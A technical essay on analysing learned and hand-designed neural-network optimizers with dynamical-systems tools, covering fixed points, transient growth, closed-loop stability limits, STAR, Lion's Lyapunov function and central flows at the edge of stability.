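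OPEN has a schedule in a weaker sense. Goldie and colleagues divided each update by the value of the parameter it changed and found that this relative step size fell during training in all five environments they examined, though it fell less in Ant, where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The updates themselves stayed roughly constant in size while the parameters grew. If a parameter grows from 0.1 to 1 and its updates stay at 0.01, the relative step falls from 10% to 1%. A hand-written schedule and the motion of the GRU's state, by contrast, both lower the learning rate directly.

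Part of the difference may come from the meta-objective. OPEN's meta-training rewarded only the agent's final performance. Agents trained with OPEN often had lower returns at first than those trained with other optimizers, but overtook them later. The 2021 study's meta-objective rewarded early progress, which favors a high learning rate as soon as the optimizer can use one safely.

Goldie and colleagues tested whether information about time and depth is useful. They removed one input at a time, meta-trained 17 optimizers for each version on a shortened form of the video game Breakout, and evaluated each optimizer on 64 training runs. Performance fell when they removed the fraction of training completed, OPEN's second clock (which tracks progress through the current batch of experience), or the parameter's depth in the network. Removing depth also left more of the agent's neurons inactive.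 These experiments are better evidence of a benefit than the 2021 study, which never removed a schedule or a difference between layers to see whether performance suffered.

They don't explain the MNIST result, because OPEN receives less of the suspected signal. A normalization step rescales gradients before they enter OPEN so that their mean square within each parameter array is 1. This removes differences in typical gradient size between layers' weights, and between weights and biases. OPEN therefore has to rely mainly on its depth input to treat layers differently, while the MNIST optimizer received only gradients. Goldie and colleagues don't break down the step sizes by layer, so it is also unknown whether OPEN gives later layers larger steps. They add that the optimizer has too many interacting parts for strong claims about its behavior.

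## Where fixed-point analysis stops applying

The GRUs in the 2021 study suit fixed-point analysis well because they settle near fixed points late in a run, keep all their memory in a learned hidden vector, and compute each parameter's step from only that parameter's own gradients. But even these GRUs are far from their fixed points early in a run. Many later designs suit the analysis less well because most of their memory is hand-designed or because they share information between the parameters being optimized.

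### The first steps of a run

The meta-objective in the 2021 study rewards early progress, so the learned optimizers probably gain much of their lead over momentum in the first steps. Gradients also tend to be largest and change fastest in these steps, which drives the state away from the point around which the momentum analysis linearizes.

The one-unit optimizer, $h' = \tanh(0.9h + g)$ with $\Delta x = -0.1h'$, shows how large the error can be. Suppose it starts at $h = 0$ and receives gradients of 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, as it might when the loss falls quickly. Over these five steps it moves its parameter by −0.42. Its linear approximation, $h' = 0.9h + g$, moves the parameter by −1.36, more than three times as far. In a real run, the two versions would also receive different gradients because their parameters would differ.

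Fixed points for nonzero gradients help only partly, because they show where the state would settle if the gradient stayed constant, and here the gradient halves at every step. With the gradient held at 0.5, the one-unit optimizer needed four steps to come within 0.01 of its fixed point. Update functions remain valid, since researchers can compute them with the full network in any state, but the description of the memory as a set of decay rates becomes unreliable.

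### Transient growth

Eigenvalues can mislead even where the linear approximation is accurate. Consider a linear optimizer with two units:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} -0.01 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.8, are below 1, so every displacement eventually fades. A single gradient of 1 displaces the state by $b$, which has length 1. After $k$ further steps the displacement is

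$$J^k b = \begin{pmatrix} 10\,(0.9^k - 0.8^k) \\ 0.8^k \end{pmatrix}$$

Its length grows to about 2.7 after six steps and doesn't fall below 1 again until step 22. This temporary increase is called transient growth.

The eigenvectors, $(1, 0)$ and $(-10, 1)$, point in almost opposite directions. The displacement $b$ is ten times the first plus the second, so it consists of two large components that nearly cancel. The second component shrinks faster, so it cancels less of the first, and the displacement grows at first. This growth can't happen if the eigenvectors are orthogonal and all eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude. A symmetric Jacobian would have orthogonal eigenvectors, but nothing in meta-training makes a GRU's Jacobian symmetric.

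Transient growth can make it misleading to interpret each mode as a separate momentum term. By the formula for a mode's learning rate, the mode with eigenvalue 0.9 has a learning rate of 0.1, and the mode with eigenvalue 0.8 has a learning rate of −0.1. Their downhill and uphill contributions cancel at first, so the optimizer doesn't initially respond to the gradient. Its response peaks six steps later at −0.027 times the gradient. Deleting the uphill mode would produce an immediate step of −0.1 times the gradient, almost four times the largest step in the full response.

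Researchers can check for this by computing the largest singular value of $J$, which is the most one step can stretch any displacement. Here it is about 1.49, although both eigenvalues are below 1. The largest singular value of $J^k$ gives the maximum stretch over $k$ steps. Running a single mode as an optimizer also tests for hidden cancellation, and the GRU that recovered momentum passed that test.

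### When the resting states form a line

On MNIST, the resting states form a line, and the eigenvalue along it is close to 1. If the 0.9 in the example becomes 1, the same gradient eventually shifts the state by 5 along the line, and the shift never fades. A direction in which the state decays quickly can therefore still affect what the optimizer stores for the rest of the run.

Small errors in an eigenvalue near 1 also matter more as runs get longer. Over 2,000 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.999 shrinks a displacement to 14% of its original size, while an eigenvalue of 1.001 increases it to 738%. When an eigenvalue is this close to 1, the nonlinear terms may decide whether the state drifts, as in the cases that the Hartman–Grobman theorem excludes.

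*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* criticizes the usual treatment of such lines, arguing that the threshold for slow points is subjective and that linear approximations are valid around fixed points but not around slow points. Sussillo and Barak are less strict and accept a linearization at a slow point as long as the linear term exceeds the drift. Under either view, a slow point found on the MNIST line can't show by itself whether the state would stay there.

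### Learning where to linearize

Smith and colleagues address the problem of states that move between regions with different linear approximations. The standard method gives a collection of fixed points but doesn't say which one to use for a given state, so researchers usually take the nearest. Smith and colleagues instead train a small network $E$, the expansion network, to choose the point. In the notation used above, with $a$ for the state of the linear system and the gradient linearized around zero, their model is

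$$e_k = E(a_k), \qquad a_{k+1} = e_k + J(e_k)\,(a_k - e_k) + B(e_k)\,g_k$$

Here $J(e_k)$ and $B(e_k)$ are the recurrent network's derivatives with respect to its state and its input, evaluated at $e_k$. Each step is linear given the point $E$ selects, but that point can change from step to step. Smith and colleagues call this a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system.

The recurrent network and its switching approximation are trained jointly to perform the task. One penalty keeps $e_k$ near a fixed point of the network, and another keeps the approximate state $a_k$ near the true state. The fixed-point penalty has by far the largest weight because the method depends on $e_k$ being close to a fixed point.

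In a decision task, a context input determined which of two noisy signals the network had to add up and which it had to ignore. The model found a line of approximate fixed points for each context. Each point had a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, which added up the relevant signal, while the other modes faded quickly. A network trained without the extra penalties learned essentially the same solution. On recordings from a monkey's motor system, the points varied slightly, but the eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every step of every trial, so one linear system was enough.

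On the three-bit memory task, an ordinary GRU used stable fixed points with saddles between them. The jointly trained GRU instead used eight barely stable fixed points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the ordinary GRU's weights, the network switched to this second solution.

None of Smith and colleagues' three tasks involves a learned optimizer, and their model would have to change to represent the optimizers in the 2021 study. With the state held fixed, $a_{k+1}$ is a linear function of $g_k$, so every update function is a straight line. The model can represent a learning rate that varies with the state, but not clipping or the MNIST curve that turns back at large gradients. For the three-bit task, Smith and colleagues rewrote the inputs so that the network did not have to respond to them nonlinearly. Gradients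 can't be rewritten this way because the optimizer's response depends partly on their size. However, Smith and colleagues mention a version in which $E$ also receives the current input, which would allow curved update functions.

One could also freeze a trained GRU and train only $E$. This would preserve the optimizer's mechanism, but the GRU could no longer adapt to the approximation, and that adaptation is the main reason the approximation is so accurate. A poor fit would still be informative, because Smith and colleagues expect their approximation to fail only where switching between linearizations around fixed points describes the dynamics badly.

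### Replacing the network with a few variables

The 2025 study of reduced models describes a network by its motion on a curved surface through a fixed point. A state on the surface stays on it, and nearby states approach it exponentially fast. The SSMLearn algorithm fits polynomials to the shape of the surface and the motion on it. Once the network's state is close to the surface, a few variables can describe a network with many units.

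The study's first example is a network with 100 units trained on a decision task like the one above. For a constant input, a single variable $\eta$ is enough:

$$\dot\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i\,\eta^i$$

With the sensory input on, this equation has an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, which correspond to the two decisions. The equation reproduced the full network's trajectories with an average error of about 3%. Changing the input moves the unstable fixed point, and the network's decision depends on which side of that point its state starts on. No single linear approximation can describe this behavior, because a linear system can't have several isolated fixed points.

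Earlier researchers had described a line of slow points in this network with the sensory input off. According to the new study, the line is a one-dimensional slow surface along which the state drifts toward a single stable fixed point. The MNIST optimizer's line could have the same structure. If so, the learning rates it stores for each parameter would slowly converge instead of persisting indefinitely. A reduced model keeps the nonlinear terms, so it could reveal this convergence and estimate how long it takes.

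The study applies its method to networks from neuroscience, not to optimizers. SSMLearn works from trajectories, so it could be used on a trained GRU without changing the weights. It is less suited to the first steps of a run. The reduced equation holds only once the state is close to the surface, and its coefficients are based on a constant input. The study treats noise as a small disturbance around that constant, but early gradients may change by much more. The method is therefore more promising for the MNIST line and the learning-rate schedules than for early training.

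### Optimizers with hand-built memory

Many later designs feed a small network running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, with decay rates that the designers choose in advance, and the network computes the step. VeLO (2022) took about 4,000 TPU-months to meta-train. *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, Celo, which took 24 GPU-hours. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reduced this to 4.5 GPU-hours.

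| Optimizer | Fixed by hand | Learned | Where a fixed-point search could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | running averages | the step network and a recurrent network that sets its weights | the recurrent network |
| Celo | running averages | the step network and a recurrent network that sets the learning rate | the recurrent network |
| Celo2 | running averages, schedule, weight decay, processing of the step | the step network | nowhere |

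Celo2 keeps three running averages of each parameter's gradient, with decay rates of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and one of the squared gradient, with a decay rate of 0.95. It also averages squared gradients over the rows and columns of each weight matrix. If the gradient stays at $g^*$, the averages settle at $g^*$ and $(g^*)^2$. The eigenvalues at this fixed point are the decay rates, so a researcher who found momentum in Celo2 would only be rediscovering its design.

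Moudgil and colleagues chose one of these rates, the decay rate for the squared gradient, by comparing validation losses. A language model with 30 million parameters reached a loss of 3.812 with a rate of 0.95 and 3.893 with a rate of 0.999.

### What remains to analyze in VeLO

VeLO has some learned memory. Each array of parameters, such as a weight matrix, has its own copy of an LSTM with 512 hidden units. The LSTM sets the weights of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units each, which computes the step for each parameter in the array. The LSTM's inputs include the mean and variance of the array's parameters, averages of its gradients, the training loss and the fraction of training completed.

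A fixed point of this LSTM would be a state in which an array keeps the same update rule. To find one, a researcher would hold the inputs at values from a real run and minimize the same quantity $q$ as for a GRU. This might work reasonably well even though the fraction of the run completed keeps changing, because in a run of 10,000 steps it changes by only 0.0001 per step. If the LSTM settles much faster than that, its state should follow a slowly moving fixed point, and that path would show how the update rule changes during training. A researcher could learn little about the actual rule from the fixed points if the LSTM settles more slowly.

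The copies of the LSTM also exchange a global signal, the maximum of their outputs. Holding that signal constant isolates one copy but leaves out its interaction with the others. Including it means searching for fixed points over the states of all copies at once, and the size of that search grows with the number of arrays in the model. Update functions are more practical to study because, at a chosen step, one can keep the weights the LSTM has produced and vary the inputs to the tiny network.

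VeLO's meta-objective is the final loss, not the average loss, which also makes its behavior harder to interpret step by step. *VeLO* reports that the optimizer can let the loss level off or even rise during part of a run, so a low learning rate at some step might serve later steps rather than reflect current conditions. *VeLO* lists reverse-engineering the optimizer's techniques as an open question and cites the 2021 study as an example of how to do it. *Pylo* now includes a PyTorch implementation of VeLO, so this work no longer requires the original JAX code.

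It is uncertain how much better VeLO is than hand-designed optimizers. On the 83 small test tasks that its designers assembled, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on every task, and more than four times as fast on about half. But when they used VeLO to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor baseline. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) re-evaluated VeLO on four workloads and found it sensitive to the number of steps the user tells it to expect. VeLO trailed Adam in training speed but reached targets on validation data sooner. An explanation of VeLO would therefore have to cover how it affects performance on new data as well as how it reduces the training loss.

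### What remains to analyze in Celo and Celo2

Celo separates the learning rate from the rest of the update rule. The step network is meta-trained first and then frozen, and an LSTM is trained to multiply all steps by a single number. The LSTM's inputs are features of the loss and of progress through training. A fixed-point search could show, for example, how long a sudden rise in the loss affects the schedule.

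Celo2 has no learned schedule. The user chooses the learning rate and a conventional schedule, so only the step network remains to be explained. The network has two hidden layers of eight units, but it takes many inputs, including the gradient, the parameter's value and all the running averages. Plotting its output against the gradient alone would show only one slice of the function it computes.

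Celo2's network allows an analysis that needs no fixed point and no approximation, because each hidden unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes a positive input through unchanged. For any given combination of active units, the network's output is therefore exactly a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The 16 hidden units allow at most 65,536 combinations. A researcher could record which ones occur in real runs and read off the weight of each running average. The inputs should come from real runs because the averages are related, so many sets of input values would never occur. If the three gradient averages had positive weights and the other inputs had almost none, the network would be computing aggregated momentum in that region. This analysis describes only the network's output, not the later processing.

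Another comparison by Moudgil and colleagues helps show how much the learned function contributes. Muon, a hand-written optimizer for weight matrices, processes its steps in almost the same way as Celo2 but starts from momentum instead of the output of a learned network. On a language model with 124 million parameters, the two optimizers were set up to differ only in this starting point and their tuned learning rates. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final validation losses were 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. Even a complete explanation of Celo2's step network would therefore account for very little of the final result on this task.

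The larger tests isolate the learned part less well. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on four tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. It then trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters stably and did better than tuned AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay. But Celo2 also processes its steps in a way that AdamW doesn't, and adding that processing to an already trained version improved its performance in tests on a smaller model.

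### When parameters share information

That processing also affects the basic definition of an update function. For most weight matrices, Celo2 collects the step network's outputs into a matrix and orthogonalizes it, which makes all the singular values approximately equal. The step for one parameter then depends on the outputs for all the others. With exact orthogonalization, for example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 0.89 & 0.45 \\ -0.45 & 0.89 \end{pmatrix}$$

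Only the upper-right entry differs between the two inputs, but all four entries of the result change. The lower-left parameter now moves even though the network's output for it is zero. Raising the 3 to a 6 in the first matrix would change nothing.

One can still plot a parameter's step against its own gradient by fixing every other gradient in the matrix, but the curve depends on those other gradients, so there is no longer one curve per optimizer state. Since orthogonalization is a known formula, it is easier to analyze the step network first and apply the formula afterwards. Even before orthogonalization, though, the parameters are not fully independent, because Celo2 divides each input by its typical size across the matrix.

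VeLO's sharing is less of a problem for large arrays. The LSTM receives averages over each array, so in a matrix with a million entries, a change in one gradient shifts the mean by only a millionth as much. An update function for a single parameter, with everything else held fixed, therefore describes that parameter's immediate response well. It would be less reliable for a bias array with ten entries.

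A more general replacement for the effective learning rate is a matrix of derivatives, which shows how each parameter's step changes with every gradient:

$$A_{ij} = -\frac{\partial \Delta x_i}{\partial g_j}$$

For a component-wise optimizer, the matrix of derivatives of the steps with respect to the gradients is diagonal, and at zero gradient its diagonal entries are the effective learning rates. For a model with a billion parameters, this matrix is far too large to store, but automatic differentiation can compute its product with a chosen vector. Researchers could use this to measure, for example, how strongly a change in one neuron's gradients affects the steps of the other neurons in its layer.

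Such measurements matter most when the sharing is learned. GradMetaNet, a 2025 architecture for networks that take gradients as input, uses learned layers to process gradients from across a model jointly. An optimizer built on it has no separate rule for each parameter that researchers could isolate and plot, and its final step is not a known formula that accounts for the mixing.

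## Behavior that depends on the optimizer and the problem together

A fixed-point search treats the gradient as an outside input. In a real run, each step moves the parameter, and the parameter's new value determines the next gradient. For a single parameter with loss $f$, the combined system is

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, f'(x_k)), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

The optimizer and the inner problem form a closed loop whose state includes both the parameter and the optimizer state. The loop's eigenvalues depend on the curvature of the loss, so an optimizer whose own dynamics are stable can still diverge if the curvature is too high.

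### A stability limit for momentum

Take the loss $f(x) = \tfrac12 c x^2$, where $c$ is the curvature, so the gradient is $cx$. Substituting this gradient into the momentum rule gives a linear system for the parameter and its velocity:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\alpha c & \beta \\ -\alpha c & \beta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues $z$ are the roots of

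$$z^2 - (1 + \beta - \alpha c)\,z + \beta = 0$$

The product of the two roots is $\beta$. If they form a complex pair, both have size $\sqrt\beta$, which is below 1. Instability can therefore start only when a real root passes 1 or −1. Setting $z = 1$ gives $\alpha c = 0$, a flat loss. Setting $z = -1$ gives $\alpha c = 2(1+\beta)$, so the closed loop is stable for

$$0 < c < \frac{2(1+\beta)}{\alpha}$$

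With a decay rate of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 38. Between curvatures of about 0.03 and 37.97, the roots are complex, and the distance from the minimum shrinks by about 5% per step on average. At a curvature of 40, the roots are −0.6 and −1.5, so the parameter jumps across the minimum at each step and lands 50% farther away. The optimizer's own eigenvalue is 0.9 in both cases, so a fixed-point search would classify its resting state as an attractor.

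The one-unit optimizer $h' = \tanh(0.9h + g)$, with $\Delta x = -0.1h'$, has the same linear part and therefore the same limit. At a curvature of 40, however, it settles into a cycle between $X$ and $-X$ rather than diverging, because no step can exceed 0.1. Each step in the cycle has size $2X$, so $h$ alternates between $20X$ and $-20X$. Substituting these values into the rule gives $20X = \tanh(22X)$, whose nonzero solution is $X \approx 0.025$. The optimizer never reaches the minimum, but its saturation keeps the error small.

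For a linearized GRU with several modes, the same calculation gives a limit that depends on all of them. If the decay rates $\lambda_a$ lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rates $\alpha_a$ are positive, the loop is stable for

$$0 < c < \frac{2}{\sum_a \alpha_a/(1+\lambda_a)}$$

Adding a mode with a decay rate of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1 to the momentum example lowers the stability limit from 38 to about 13. This mode has no memory, so it would be easy to overlook in a plot of eigenvalues, but it affects stability more than the slow mode does.

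With many parameters, the curvature becomes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$. For a linear component-wise optimizer, the calculation holds separately along each eigenvector of $H$, with its eigenvalue as $c$. The direction of highest curvature determines whether the run is stable.

### A stability theorem for learned optimizers

Learned optimizers often diverge in runs longer than those used in meta-training. To address this, Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein used closed-loop analysis to design a better one in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (2022). Metz and Sohl-Dickstein had also worked on the 2021 study.

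They studied a noisy quadratic model, in which the minimum of a quadratic loss moves to a random position $\xi_k$ at every step. The random movement imitates training on a different sample of data each time. The optimizer combines plain gradient descent with a learned matrix $P$:

$$g_k = H(x_k - \xi_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k - (\alpha I + P)\,g_k$$

Substituting the gradient gives the closed loop:

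$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + (I - A)\,\xi_k, \qquad A = I - (\alpha I + P)H$$

If every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, the average loss stays bounded however long the run lasts. The noise raises the loss but does not affect whether the loop is stable.

Their theorem translates this requirement into conditions on the learned part. For a symmetric $P$ and a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in size if

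$$-\alpha \le \lambda_{\min}(P) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_{\max}(P) \le \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)} - \alpha$$

The lower bound prevents the combined step from going uphill, and the upper bound prevents it from overshooting so far that oscillations grow. Suppose the largest curvature is 10. Without the gradient descent term, the eigenvalues of $P$ must lie between 0 and 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.1$, they can lie between −0.1 and 0.1. This range suits an untrained network much better because its outputs are as likely to point uphill as downhill.

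Harrison and colleagues state the theorem for any diagonalizable $P$ with real eigenvalues, but their proof needs $P$ to be symmetric, and the broader version is false. Take $\alpha = 0$ and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $P$ are 1 and 0.5, within the permitted range of 0 to 1.33, but $A$ has an eigenvalue of about −5.4. The eigenvectors of $P$ are nearly parallel, the same property that causes transient growth in a GRU.

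Instability also interferes with meta-training. The loss at step $t$ is a polynomial of degree $2t$ in the entries of $A$, so in an unstable loop the gradients used for meta-training grow very rapidly with the length of the run. In an experiment with two parameters and runs of 50 steps, a well-chosen $\alpha$ led to near-optimal performance in under 1,000 rounds of meta-training. With poor choices, meta-training took up to 100 times as many rounds or never succeeded.

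### The STAR optimizer

The analysis led Harrison and colleagues to make three main changes to an existing learned optimizer, a network with 197 weights that acts on each parameter separately:

- They added a conventional descent step, a combination of Adam and aggregated momentum. The network has an extra output that scales this step up or down. Without it, the network would have to cancel any unwanted part of the step exactly, and small errors in the cancellation could make the loop less stable.
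- They applied strong weight decay to the network during meta-training. This keeps the learned part of the step small, as the upper bound requires.
- They divided the network's output by a running measure of gradient size. In the quadratic model, an idealized version of this division, which uses $H^{-1/2}$, changes $2/\lambda_{\max}(H)$ in the upper bound to $2/\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$. For a largest curvature of 100, the bound rises from 0.02 to 0.2, before subtracting $\alpha$.

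They named the result STAR, for "stabilized through ample regularization". After meta-training on runs of 2,000 steps, STAR remained stable for almost 100 times as many steps, while the original optimizer diverged when run for longer than it was trained on. STAR also transferred to new problems after meta-training on only one task, training a small network to classify images of clothing. One was a transformer language model with 175 times more parameters, which STAR trained for five times as many steps. The original optimizer diverged on this task and on the three others the researchers highlight, including a recurrent language model.

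On these tasks, STAR did about as well as Adam with a tuned learning rate, and sometimes better, but only with a suitable amount of weight decay in meta-training. The highlighted tasks were also selected from a set of 16.

The theorem doesn't guarantee any of this. It covers an optimizer with no memory, a fixed matrix $P$ and a constant Hessian, whereas STAR is nonlinear and uses several running averages. Its designers chose averages that are stable by themselves, but the closed loop can still be unstable, as it can with momentum. They leave the joint analysis of optimizers with hidden states to future work, calling it computationally and analytically difficult. The main evidence for the changes is therefore experimental, and the quadratic model offers a plausible reason why the changes help. Stability is also only a minimum requirement, since an optimizer that never updates the parameters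 also meets it.

### Lion and the problem it solves

A short formula doesn't make the closed loop obvious either. Lion is an optimizer that an evolutionary search through programs produced in 2023. With $\mu$ for the strength of weight decay, its rule is

$$x' = x + \alpha\big(\operatorname{sign}(\beta_1 m - (1-\beta_1)g) - \mu x\big), \qquad m' = \beta_2 m - (1-\beta_2) g$$

The usual settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. The current gradient has about 11 times as much weight as the previous one in determining the direction.

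Lion combines three familiar parts, momentum, the sign function and weight decay. It worked well on large models, but nobody had shown which problem it solves. Later that year, Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that every parameter lies between $-1/\mu$ and $1/\mu$.

The limit itself follows from a short calculation. The sign function never exceeds 1 in size, so as long as $\alpha\mu$ is at most 1,

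$$|x'| - \frac1\mu \le (1-\alpha\mu)\left(|x| - \frac1\mu\right)$$

A parameter outside the range therefore moves closer to it at every step, and a parameter inside never leaves. Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with $\mu = 10$, and within about 200 steps all its weights were between −0.1 and 0.1. The calculation depends only on the size of the sign function's output. A GRU optimizer's steps are also bounded, so adding this kind of weight decay would confine the weights it trains to a range, whatever the GRU had learned.

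It is harder to show that Lion minimizes the loss within the range. The loss can rise temporarily when momentum carries a parameter uphill, so a proof needs some other quantity that never increases. Such a quantity is called a Lyapunov function. The argument is easiest to follow for one parameter in continuous time, without the extra weight on the current gradient:

$$\dot x = \operatorname{sign}(m) - \mu x, \qquad \dot m = -f'(x) - m$$

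In this case the Lyapunov function is

$$E(x, m) = f(x) + |m| - \mu x m$$

Inside the permitted range, $\mu x$ is at most 1 in size, so $|m| - \mu x m$ is never negative. It acts as a charge for stored momentum. Wherever $m$ is not zero, the rate of change of $E$ is

$$\dot E = (f' - \mu m)\,\dot x + (\operatorname{sign}(m) - \mu x)\,\dot m$$

Both terms contain the factor $\operatorname{sign}(m) - \mu x$. Taking it out cancels the gradient and leaves

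$$\dot E = -(1+\mu)\,(|m| - \mu x m) \le 0$$

The system can come to rest inside the range or at one of its limits. If $m = 0$ inside the range, $\dot m = 0$ requires a gradient of zero, as at an ordinary minimum. If $x$ sits at the upper limit $1/\mu$ with $m > 0$, then $m = -f'(x)$, so the loss would still fall if $x$ could increase. The lower limit works the same way. These are the standard first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, although a saddle point can also satisfy them.

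The full proof covers many parameters and the extra weight on the current gradient. It also covers a family of optimizers in which the gradient of another convex function replaces the sign function, and each choice of function corresponds to a different constraint or penalty. For discrete steps, Chen and colleagues prove convergence only up to an error proportional to the learning rate. They found the Lyapunov function partly by guesswork and say that they lack a physical intuition for it. They also do not know whether it is a coincidence that a search program found an algorithm with this property.

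Lion's update function would have shown little of this. It is flat except for one jump, at a gradient of $9m$, so its slope at zero gradient is zero whenever $m$ is nonzero. That slope is the usual definition of the effective learning rate, which makes Lion's effective learning rate zero in almost every state. The constraint appears only when the system being analyzed includes the parameter itself.

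The constraint doesn't affect every run. According to *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024), if $\alpha\mu \le 1/(2T)$, weights that start within half the permitted range stay within three quarters of it for $T$ steps. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.0001$ and $\mu = 1$, the condition holds for runs of up to 5,000 steps, so from such a start Lion in effect solves the unconstrained problem. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) proves a convergence rate for gradients with extreme noise, again with weights that stay inside the range.

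Researchers have also used the Lyapunov analysis to understand variants of the rule and related optimizers. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) applies the decay only when momentum is already pushing a weight toward zero, which removes the term responsible for the constraint from the Lyapunov function. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the argument to Muon with weight decay, where the constraint limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

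### How oscillations change the curvature

The stability limits for momentum and STAR assume constant curvature. In a neural network, curvature changes during training, and the optimizer's oscillations help control it. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) developed a way to calculate the long-term effect of these oscillations in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*.

Gradient descent on the full training set is stable on a quadratic as long as the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the sharpness $S$, stays below $2/\alpha$. Sharpness tends to rise as a network trains, and researchers can't yet explain why. In one run, the sharpness of an image-classifying transformer trained with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.01$ reached the limit of 200 at around step 2,900. Gradient descent then oscillated more and more strongly, and the loss rose, as it would on a quadratic. The network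 then moved to a region of lower sharpness instead of diverging, and the oscillations died down. This cycle repeated for the rest of training, while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

The loss $\tfrac12 y x^2$ shows how this can happen. When $x = 0$, its curvature in the $x$ direction is $y$. Gradient descent gives

$$x' = (1 - \alpha y)\,x, \qquad y' = y - \tfrac12\alpha x^2$$

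The step reduces $y$ whichever side of the valley $x$ is on, and larger oscillations reduce it faster. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the limit is 20. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 21$, the oscillation grows to about 1.82 over ten steps. By then $y$ has fallen to 19.9, so the oscillation starts to shrink. A quadratic approximation holds $y$ at 21 and predicts growth of 10% per step forever.

The same effect occurs in any smooth loss. If the parameters oscillate around a point $\bar x$ along the steepest direction with variance $\sigma^2$, then the average gradient is approximately

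$$\nabla L(\bar x) + \tfrac12 \sigma^2\,\nabla S(\bar x)$$

The second term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic model leaves out. This term makes gradient descent reduce the sharpness as well as the loss.

Cohen and colleagues use this average to replace the jagged path of gradient descent with a smooth one, the central flow. They don't need to calculate individual oscillations. Since sharpness hovers around $2/\alpha$, they choose the one value of $\sigma^2$ that holds it there:

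$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2\,\langle \nabla S, -\nabla L\rangle}{\lVert \nabla S\rVert^2}$$

This formula applies when one direction is at the limit and following the loss gradient alone would increase the sharpness. A more general version handles several oscillating directions and allows directions to enter and leave the regime.

### What RMSProp adapts to

RMSProp's formula has been public for more than a decade, but it doesn't show which learning rate the optimizer will use. Its running average $s$ depends on the gradients, which depend on its own steps. On the quadratic $\tfrac12 c x^2$, with $\epsilon$ ignored, the rule has a cycle between $X$ and $-X$. The gradient then has constant size $cX$, so $\sqrt s = cX$ and each step has size $\alpha$. A step from $X$ to $-X$ has size $2X$, so $X = \alpha/2$, and the factor that multiplies the gradient is

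$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt s} = \frac{\alpha}{c\alpha/2} = \frac{2}{c}$$

This is the largest stable learning rate for gradient descent on that loss. It doesn't depend on $\alpha$, because doubling $\alpha$ doubles the oscillation, which doubles $\sqrt s$ and cancels the change.

Cohen and colleagues find the same behavior in neural networks for a simplified RMSProp with one running average for the whole model. At the edge of stability, its step size stays close to $2/S$ on average, even as the sharpness $S$ changes. The setting $\alpha$ affects the path only by changing how strong the oscillations are, and hence how much they reduce curvature. A higher $\alpha$ often slows progress at first, but it leads to flatter regions where the optimizer can take larger steps.

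In full RMSProp, each parameter has its own step size $\eta_i$. During training, these step sizes usually approach values that depend only on the current weights. They are the solution of an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\eta_i > 0}\ \sum_i \frac{1}{\eta_i} + \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\sum_i \eta_i g_i^2 \qquad \text{such that } H \preceq 2\,\operatorname{diag}(1/\eta_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at the averaged weights, and the constraint keeps the closed loop stable. The first sum favors large step sizes, while the second limits them but matters less as $\alpha$ increases. RMSProp thus adapts to the Hessian without computing it, because steep directions produce oscillations, which enlarge the gradients it averages.

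### How well central flows predict training

The derivation is informal, so the evidence comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures, including convolutional networks, transformers and an LSTM, on a subset of the CIFAR-10 images or an artificial sorting task. The central flows closely matched the weights and the smoothed loss over long runs. They also predicted the variance of the oscillations, although the individual oscillations looked erratic. A conventional continuous-time approximation, which leaves out the oscillations, drifted away from the actual training path once training reached the edge of stability.

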